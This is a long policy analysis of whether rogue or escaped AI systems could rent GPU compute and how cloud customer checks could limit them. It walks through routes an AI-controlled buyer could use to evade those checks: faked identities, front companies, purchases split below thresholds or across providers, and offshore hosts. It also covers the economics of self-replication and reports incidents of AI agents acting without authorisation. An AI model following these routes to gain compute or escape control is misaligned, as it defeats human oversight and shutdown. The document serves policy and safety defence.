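At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would produce about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than 0.5% of the compute used in Grok 4's final training run. The BIS threshold is therefore low enough to stop a covered company from renting a frontier training cluster in one place. But it leaves room to run many agents, since about 300 B300s could serve between 700 and 2,400 Kimi agents, depending on how much each agent reads.

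According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks this difference may lead Chinese AI companies to train their models inside China and run the finished models overseas.

A threshold based on monthly GPU-hours would work better for finding AI buyers. Two H100s running continuously use 1,460 GPU-hours a month, whereas fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 180. A threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours would cover the smallest Qwen copy running continuously and exclude most students and hobbyists. It would also cover every small business that keeps a chatbot running, so a regulator would ask many more companies to identify themselves, most of them harmless.

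### Cost, privacy and displacement

Providers object first to the cost. Suppose that verifying one customer costs $100 in fees and staff time, which is an assumption. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, the check adds:

| Customer | First month's rent | Cost of the check as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s | $1.6 million | 0.006% |
| 18 H100s | $39,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 H100s | $4,300 | 2.3% |
| A $25 prepaid balance | $25 | 400% |

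Checking every account would ruin the cheapest part of the market, but checking only customers who keep two GPUs running would cost little. Delay is the bigger commercial worry, because the only provider checking customers would lose some of them to faster rivals. Legally requiring all providers to check removes that disadvantage at home, but not against foreign competitors.

Turning customers away costs more. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That figure reflects a ban on sales to certain countries. Providers would lose far less business under a rule that only required customers to identify themselves, since most could do so.

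Privacy is a harder problem because hundreds of GPU clouds would hold passport scans and ownership records, and many neoclouds have weak security. A specialist company could check each customer once and send the clouds only a confirmation. This would keep the documents in one well-guarded place, but that company would be an attractive target. Some customers, such as activists who fear their own government, also have honest reasons for staying anonymous. Most of them would avoid the checks if the rules applied only above a certain number of GPU-hours.

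Privacy objections grow when providers go beyond checking customers' identities and monitor their workloads. Providers can use billing records to distinguish training from inference, but to learn what a model is doing, they would have to inspect customers' data. Hospitals and law firms would refuse this, and encrypted computing increasingly prevents it.

The third objection is that customers turned away in one place go somewhere worse. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports a surge in B300 sales, which GPU Mart attributes to the November rule. Stan also describes a vendor in Shenzhen whose customers include Russians and Iranians. Authorities can question the operator of a registered data centre about its chips, but once a chip is resold, they may not know where it is.

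Supporters can reply that moving to a provider abroad takes the buyer time and money, and that the best chips remain subject to American export law wherever they go. This argument is convincing for large clusters, which few providers can supply, but much weaker for a buyer who needs two GPUs and could find them in dozens of countries. Checks on small customers would therefore lose much of their value unless several governments adopted them together.

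### Testing the rules on five buyers

Officials wrote the BIS rule and the 2024 proposal with human buyers in mind. The table shows how both would apply to five kinds of AI-controlled buyer if the 2024 proposal had become law.

| Buyer | BIS rule | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An AI with invented identity papers | No check on a small customer; due diligence on a large one abroad | The provider verifies a customer who appears foreign, by a method it chooses |
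| A real company that an AI directs | Nothing to find unless its headquarters or parent are in a covered country | The company and its owners pass |
| Many purchases below the threshold | Counted together at one data centre if the operator knows they serve one company | Each foreign customer verified; nobody adds up the GPUs |
| Purchases split among providers | Not counted together unless the data centres are linked | Each provider verifies the same customer separately |
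| A provider outside the law's reach | The duty follows the chips, but enforcement is difficult | Not covered, unless it resells an American cloud |

### An AI with invented papers

Invented papers are the easiest of the five to detect, if the provider checks the right thing. A photograph of a passport can be faked, but most passports now contain a chip holding data that the issuing government has signed. A phone can read the chip and check the signature, which nobody can forge without the government's secret key. For companies, the provider can look up the registration in the official register and then contact the company through the details listed there.

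The provider must also check that the document belongs to the applicant, since a genuine passport can be stolen or borrowed. A selfie or video call used to do this fairly well, but AI can now generate convincing faces and voices. Meeting the applicant in person is stronger evidence, and a bank or post office could do this once and issue a digital credential that every provider accepted.

The 2024 proposal would have allowed weaker checks. It would also have required verification only for foreign customers, so it would have depended on how well providers established that a customer was American. Someone using a fake American identity would have faced fewer checks than a genuine Canadian customer. Verifying customers of every nationality above a set number of GPU-hours would close this gap, but would require a much larger programme.

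How soon this matters depends on how well AI systems pass the checks that exist, which AISI's self-replication tests already measure in part.

### A real company that an AI directs

Here the provider receives genuine documents from a registered company that has real officers and pays its bills. The 2024 proposal asked for any *individual* who exercised substantial control, which is close to the right question, but an AI is not an individual in law. An officer who filled in the form honestly could put down their own name.

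Customer-verification rules could address an AI-controlled buyer by adding a check on who operates the account. A provider could ask a named officer to confirm large changes and occasionally explain what the GPUs are for. The officer could repeat whatever the AI told them to say, so a plausible answer proves little. Signs of automation also prove little, because ordinary companies let AI agents start and stop their servers.

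A better test of control is whether a human can stop the system. The law could require a company officer to certify that they can shut down everything running on the account without the system's agreement. An honest company can easily certify this, even if AI agents do all its daily work. Someone knowingly fronting for a rogue AI would have to lie in writing, and someone doing so unknowingly would have a reason to check who they work for.

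Human officers are also a weakness for the AI, as they were for the chip smugglers, because investigators can question them. Rewards for informants and lighter penalties for officers who come forward would exploit this weakness. Identity checks give investigators a true name to start from, but this helps mostly after somebody has become suspicious.

### Many purchases below the threshold

A provider can add up a customer's orders only if it knows they come from the same customer. The BIS threshold applies to compute supplied "to or for" a company, so separate accounts of the same company should count together at one data centre. An operator can total them if it asks each account for its beneficial owners, but not if it asks only for an email address and a prepaid balance.

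The most obvious addition is a lower threshold, but it would have to be much lower to catch an AI. A threshold of 16 GPUs would cover the 18 H100s that hold a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not the eight B300s that can also hold it, or the two H100s that hold the smaller Qwen model. Counting H100-equivalents instead would cover the eight B300s, which count as about 20, but not the two H100s.

Repeated checks matter as much as a low threshold, because a rogue population that spends its income on more compute keeps growing after a one-time identity check at sign-up. If a population began with 18 H100s and doubled every month, it would pass the BIS threshold in the sixth month and METR's figure of 10,000 in the tenth. A provider that reviewed each owner's total compute every month would have several chances to notice the growth before the population became large, provided it could link the accounts.

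Workload signals could link accounts under different names. Accounts that load weights of the same size, contact the same outside addresses and expand at the same time may have one operator. If the model is publicly available, thousands of unrelated customers will load weights of the same size, so that signal is much stronger for a stolen model that nobody else should have.

### Purchases split among providers

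A customer with 100 H100s at each of 20 providers has 2,000 in total, well above the BIS threshold, but no single provider has a reason to look closer. Neither US measure would make the providers compare records.

Shared reporting would catch a buyer who splits purchases among several providers. Each month, providers could send a central register the verified identity and GPU-hours of every customer above a low threshold. The register's operator would add up each owner's usage and alert the providers or the authorities when the total passed a higher threshold. There is a precedent in banking, where American law lets banks share information with each other about suspected money laundering. A government body or a neutral clearing house would have to run the register, because competing cloud providers should not see each other's customer lists.

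The register could store a code computed from each owner's identity instead of the name. Reports on the same owner would still match, but staff would see only codes unless a total was high enough to justify looking up the name. This would partly address the privacy objection, but the register would still be a record of who uses large amounts of AI compute, and governments might want it for other purposes.

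If twenty real companies with different owners all took instructions from one AI, the register would list twenty modest customers, and adding up purchases by owner would not link them. Shared reporting therefore catches a single owner who buys from many providers, but investigators would need the workload signals or a witness to detect a network of separate fronts.

### A provider outside the law's reach

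The BIS rule reaches further than most national laws because it is tied to the chips and applies to data centres in any country. Morrison Foerster explains that an American chip is still covered when it is inside a foreign-made server, so the rule formally covers a Malaysian provider with Nvidia chips. The main penalty for a data centre that ignores the deadline is "future export restrictions", which mainly deters companies that still need to buy more chips.

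BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status among the possible consequences. This pressure could work for large clusters, since a government can find a building that draws tens of megawatts. A small host with a few servers, or a household renting out a gaming card, would be too minor to justify a trade dispute.

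Cloud providers outside American law may still have to identify their customers under local law. India's order requires a cloud in Mumbai to record its customers' names and purposes, and Chinese rules require one in Shanghai to ask for a real name. Neither government has to share those records with a foreign investigator. The most useful addition would be an agreement to share them quickly when a developer reports an escaped model, along with a contact in each country who can have an account closed the same day. China and the United States have little trust in each other on chips, but neither benefits from an uncontrolled AI running on its servers.

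## Is compute harder to get than money?

Money is harder to get than compute when a buyer wants a handful of GPUs, but compute is harder to get when the buyer wants a very large number. At late-2026 prices, a buyer could spend $10,000 a month at several kinds of provider, but could not spend $10 billion a month because providers did not have that many GPUs to rent. A rogue AI would run short of willing sellers much sooner than an ordinary company with the same income.

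### What limits a buyer

The binding constraint on a buyer is the one whose loosening would yield more running compute. Someone who rents GPUs faces three constraints: money, access (how many GPUs providers will let this buyer have) and retention (how many it can keep without being cut off). The tightest one sets the result:

running GPUs = the smallest of (GPUs it can pay for, GPUs providers will rent to it, GPUs it can keep)

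Nebius, for example, lets a new account deploy up to 32 GPUs. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, 32 H100s cost about $64,000 a month. A new customer with $30,000 a month is limited by money, since another $2,000 a month would add a GPU. With $1 million a month, the same customer would reach the GPU limit and have about $936,000 left that it couldn't spend on more GPUs until Nebius raised the limit.

Money can sometimes buy access, because a buyer whom most sellers refuse may find one by offering more. The restriction then works like a tax. A buyer that has to pay twice the market price gets half as many GPUs for its money, and the size of the premium shows how much the restriction limits what it can buy.

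### What four budgets would rent

Renting an H100 for a month (730 hours) costs about $2,000 at $2.74 an hour, the price of completed neocloud rentals in mid-October 2026. The table shows what four monthly budgets could rent at that price. For running models, it lists how many copies the GPUs could hold at 4 bits per parameter. Each copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs two H100s, and each copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 18.

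| Monthly budget | H100s | What they could run | Who could supply them | What bites first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5 | 2 copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next; none of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Self-service neoclouds, GPU marketplaces, token-paid networks | Money, unless providers have sold out |
| $1 million | 500 | 250 copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, or 27 of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Neoclouds; hyperscalers, at a higher price | Limits on new accounts, then the seller's review of the customer |
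| $100 million | 50,000 | About 2,800 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, or a tenth of Grok 4's final training run | Hyperscalers, the largest neoclouds, SpaceX | Deposit, credit and length of contract |
| $10 billion | 5 million | About 280,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, or ten training runs the size of Grok 4's | No single seller | The number of chips that exist |

The same money rents much less compute at a hyperscaler. At the average of $10.08 per GPU-hour that *Spotlight* found, $10,000 rents one H100 for a month and $1 million rents about 136.

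Some agents could run on the smallest budget without renting any GPUs. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents built on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a computer. These agents differ from one another in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes, almost two million times smaller than the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. To copy itself, an agent has to put those files on another server and start OpenClaw there. It normally uses a model that a company hosts, so it spends its money on tokens, and the company can cut off its access.

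At $1 million a month, access to compute starts to depend on who is buying. An established software company could sign a contract for 500 H100s, and its main limit would still be money. A rogue AI with no company behind it would reach the account limits first. *The Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that centralised clouds will keep requiring human payment methods. As a way round this for AI agents in general, it proposes that they bid for compute from their own cryptocurrency wallets, with smart contracts handling allocation and payment. Existing networks of this kind are too small for a large buyer. Customers spent about $84,000 a month on Akash in the first quarter of 2026, so a budget of $1 million a month would be about twelve times the network's monthly sales.

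A buyer with $100 million would struggle to spend it all on compute in a single month. The 20,000 GB300s on offer from February 2027 would be enough to use up the money, but the deposit on a one-year contract would be more than four times the budget. Few sellers would rent out that many chips for only a month, because they would then have to find another customer.

The $2.74 rent is a poor guide to how much compute $10 billion could buy. At that rent it would pay for five million H100s, more than three times the capacity of the largest data centre. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up 3% of the world's AI compute implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The buyer would need almost a quarter of that stock, and most of it belongs to five companies that use much of it themselves. The total has grown since, but rents would still rise far above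 $2.74 long before the order was filled.

### Earning the rent

A rogue AI that starts small has to earn enough to rent compute before the limits on supply matter. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who works at a French AI safety centre, treats this as one of the main questions about self-replication. Segerie supposes that a GPU costs $1 an hour. Once an AI can reliably earn that much, it can spend any surplus on more copies, and the population grows exponentially until something else stops it. Segerie expects it to level off eventually.

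If the AI spends all its income on GPUs, the growth is simple to work out:

monthly growth factor = income per GPU-hour ÷ rent per GPU-hour

If an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, an AI that earns $5.48 per GPU-hour doubles its GPUs every month. It would grow from two H100s to 10,000, METR's level of concern, in a little over a year. An AI that earns 25% more than its rent would take more than three years, and one that only breaks even would not grow.

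If the AI that earns $5.48 had to pay twice the market price to rent compute because most sellers refused it, it would stop growing. At that price, the AI with a 25% margin would run out of money. Checks on customers could therefore hold back a rogue AI without blocking every purchase, if they made compute expensive enough.

A commenter on Segerie's post thinks that competition would have a similar effect. Companies would run AI agents under their control for profit and let them rent more compute as the business grew. These agents would compete with rogue AIs for the same work, pushing the price of AI services down and the price of compute up until the two met. Part of this has happened. SemiAnalysis names demand from AI agents as one cause of the rise in rents in early 2026.

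A rogue AI would be at a disadvantage in that competition. If nobody would sign a contract with it, it would have to rent on demand, which cost about 50% more than a one-year contract in October 2025, so it would lose money on work that only just covered its competitors' rent. This disadvantage applies only to lawful work, because an AI that stole or committed fraud would have income that its lawful competitors do not.

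### The dispute over blocking purchases

Segerie's post started a debate on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI researchers discuss safety. In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that it is hard to stop a rogue AI from making money through crime, but that paying for compute is "relatively easy to stop". An AI that spent millions of dollars on compute would be, in effect, a large criminal organisation, and the authorities have many ways to detect and suppress those. Ngo also thinks that running more copies makes an AI easier to find.

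Ngo also argues that survival alone would not make such an AI very dangerous. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less compute, while fighting off attempts to shut it down. He makes an exception for superintelligent systems, which he thinks could do both.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that legitimate purchases are easy to lock down. The authorities would have to control the sale and rental of ordinary eight-GPU servers, which he thinks could be very difficult. He assumed a model with 5 terabytes of weights, running on eight to 12 of these servers. At $2.74 per GPU per hour, that would cost between $128,000 and $192,000 a month. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on three servers, which would cost about $48,000 a month. A capable model therefore needs less hardware than he assumed, which strengthens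 his point. Another participant in the debate reported renting three such servers the week before without any identity check.

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, made the fullest case that authorities could not stop every purchase. He thinks keeping rogue AIs from getting any GPUs at all would take extreme effort, because GPUs are sold in so many places and so few sellers look closely at their customers. If the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might choose looser ones to attract AI developers. He compares rogue AIs to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have found hard to eliminate despite heavy spending.

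Wijk also checked whether a very large model would need a special cluster. The steps of the estimate are:

1. The model has 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, and 20 servers with eight H100s hold it between them.
2. For each token, one server passes about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results to the next.
3. An ordinary data-centre link of 1 gigabyte a second can therefore carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halves this to be realistic.
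4. Each server then uses about 20% to 25% of its arithmetic capacity.

He calls the result borderline but probably workable. It would be slow to respond and would waste most of the chips' speed, but running the model would not require the fast links that training does. The 160 GPUs would cost about $320,000 a month, so even a model more than three times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro could cost less to run than the millions of dollars that Ngo expects to draw attention.

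However, Wijk thinks the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the GPU supply. He claims only that AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world tried. He does not claim that they could get 5% of all GPUs, compete with a well-funded company, or cause a disaster just by replicating.

Ngo is mainly talking about an AI growing large and Wijk about one surviving at all, so they can both be right. The 10,000 H100s in METR's threshold cost about $20 million a month, well into the range where Ngo expects detection. The AI in Wijk's argument might spend a few thousand dollars a month at each of many sites. The remaining disagreement is about purchases in between, from tens of thousands of dollars to a few million a month, and whether anyone would make the effort to stop them.

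On the second point, Segerie doubts that governments would act before a serious incident, partly because rules aimed at rogue AIs would also burden useful AI. Ngo replies that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue AIs too. Greenblatt thinks this is probably true, with about 60% confidence. Another commenter gave about a 60% chance to a very cautious response in which humanity hunts down all autonomous AIs.

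The response so far has been weaker than that. The United States has no general requirement that providers identify their customers, and renting up to the BIS threshold costs about $1.5 million a month at this price. As of December 2026, Ngo's claim that purchases are easy to stop describes what governments could do, while Wijk's description is closer to how the market works today, at least for small orders.

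### Can compute be scarce and misuse go unnoticed?

The subject came up again in 2026, during the argument over OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The technology writer Jon Stokes asked how, if compute is expensive and scarce, rogue AIs could run where nobody would notice them or turn them off. If GPUs are so valuable, their owners ought to know what each one is doing.

The researcher David Manheim replied that cybersecurity is terrible and that OpenAI had barely noticed its own agents. OpenAI took eight weeks to notice them, which supports his point, and ROME's misbehaviour at Alibaba continued across several training runs. In both cases, the owners had good reason to value the hardware.

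A compute shortage does not expose a buyer. It raises prices and makes providers choosier, but it gives them no reason to further investigate a customer who has passed their checks and pays on time.

Stokes' objection is stronger for large amounts of compute. The 18 H100s that hold one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro are 0.018% of a fleet of 100,000, and a company could lose track of them through a mistake in its records. If 10,000 went missing, other teams would be waiting for them and someone would ask where they were. Scarcity probably limits unauthorised use inside a company only when that use is large enough to delay somebody else's work.

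### What well-funded buyers have experienced

In early 2026, startups with plenty of money could not get the compute they wanted, which was mostly connected clusters on normal terms. Buyers willing to pay more could still find some capacity. For example, someone who needed a few B200 GPUs could rent them on Amazon's spot market for nearly four times the usual price.

The market loosened in November, so the same startups might now be limited more by money than by access when renting small clusters. If Gavin Baker's account is right, access was still the tighter limit for clusters of 1,024 GPUs or more. The tighter limit can therefore change within a few months, and a rogue AI would get compute more easily in a glut than in a shortage.

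Chinese buyers had to overcome a legal ban as well as a shortage. The usual premium on smuggled chips cut their purchasing power by a third to a half, and the highest prices reported in November 2026 cut it by about 80%.

These figures fit Wijk's view of what controls can do. A ban enforced by the United States did not stop the purchases, but it kept them to about 3% of the world's compute, even though the buyers had billions of dollars and many helpers. The comparison with a rogue AI is not exact, because Chinese companies could buy some chips legally and so needed fewer smuggled ones. They could also justify a high premium on strategic grounds, while an AI that has to earn its rent from ordinary work could not pay five times the market price for long.

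### How well AI agents do at buying compute

Operating a cloud account is no longer a serious obstacle for AI agents. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (September 2026) notes that an agent's successful request to an online service may already launch a computing environment, open an account or return a login, and examines what the new resource lets the agent do. Existing checks can confirm that a new machine is within budget and that the agent has permission to create it, but they don't determine whether the machine should have wide access to the company's systems.

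The same request can produce a machine that can read only the files for one task or one with a much broader company identity. The large clouds already separate some of these permissions. At AWS, a user who may launch a machine needs another permission to give it a particular role, and Google Cloud has a similar requirement.

An agent working for a company doesn't have to pass a provider's checks, because the company already has. It can use the company's credit, quota and payment history. If the agent began to act on its own, neither money nor access would limit it at first, and the main barrier would be the permissions the company had set. To the provider, this misuse of the account would look like the company buying more compute.

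The best tests of agents that start without such an account are AISI's self-replication tasks, which are older and part of a benchmark called RepliBench. On these tasks, the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 were better at obtaining compute than at keeping it.

AISI simulates the email and text-message verification in its cloud sign-up task, and another task has only a simple identity check. These tests can therefore show that an AI has the skill to complete a purchase, but not that a real seller would go through with it. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to.

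Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do. Getting compute was easier for the models than keeping it, and that may still be true. This suggests that keeping compute could become the binding constraint for an AI that is good at both earning money and buying compute.

### Keeping compute for months

Rent is a recurring cost, so the money from a single theft runs out quickly if an AI rents many GPUs. An AI that stole $100 million could rent 10,000 H100s for five months. The same sum would keep one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro running on 18 H100s for more than 230 years at a constant price, so a large theft would remove the money constraint for an AI that only wanted to survive.

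The provider can also end a rental at any time, which makes retention a matter of how quickly the AI can replace what it loses:

GPUs in service = new GPUs rented per month × average number of months before cut-off

An AI that rents 100 new GPUs a month and keeps each for six months has 600 in service. If providers cut it off after a week on average, it has about 23. To get back to 600, it would have to rent about 2,600 a month, and every new rental would have to pass a seller's checks. Faster detection therefore limits the AI's compute as much as stricter checks at sign-up do, even if it never stops the first rental.

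*How do you shut down an escaped model?*, a question posted in response to Ngo, asks whether providers would act. Someone who knew that a rogue AI was running on AWS would have to convince the company's staff, who might be unsure of their right to close the account. Shutting the AI down could be harder still if the account holder was helping it, since the questioner knew of no law against running a rogue AI on AWS.

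Even if the AI is legal, however, a provider can reserve the right in its contracts to suspend customers, as Exoscale already does. The larger problem is checking a report that a customer is a rogue AI. If a provider acted on every accusation, anyone could get a competitor's servers shut down by claiming a rogue AI was running on them. Providers would probably act much faster on a warning from a source they had already agreed to trust, such as the model's developer or a government agency.

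The operator of the machines can move quickly once it knows there is a problem. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had acted before AISI noticed. AISI also had a security team watching its own systems, whereas a cloud provider with thousands of customers would have much more traffic to sort through.

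A coordinated response would also make replacements harder to find. Wijk expects rogue AIs' position to worsen over time, as companies handle the production of newer and better GPUs more and more carefully. Chips already sold would stay in circulation, but they would age and break. Providers could also warn each other when they close a rogue AI's account, so that other companies close its accounts too.

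Improvements in AI work against efforts to limit rogue AIs' compute. Even at the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the compute needed for a given level of ability could be falling by up to a factor of six a year. If a coordinated response halved the compute available to rogue AIs every year, a population of fixed ability could still grow up to threefold each year. It would still fall further behind the newest models, as Ngo argues. To shrink the population, the response would have to cut the population's supply faster than the compute needed per copy falls.
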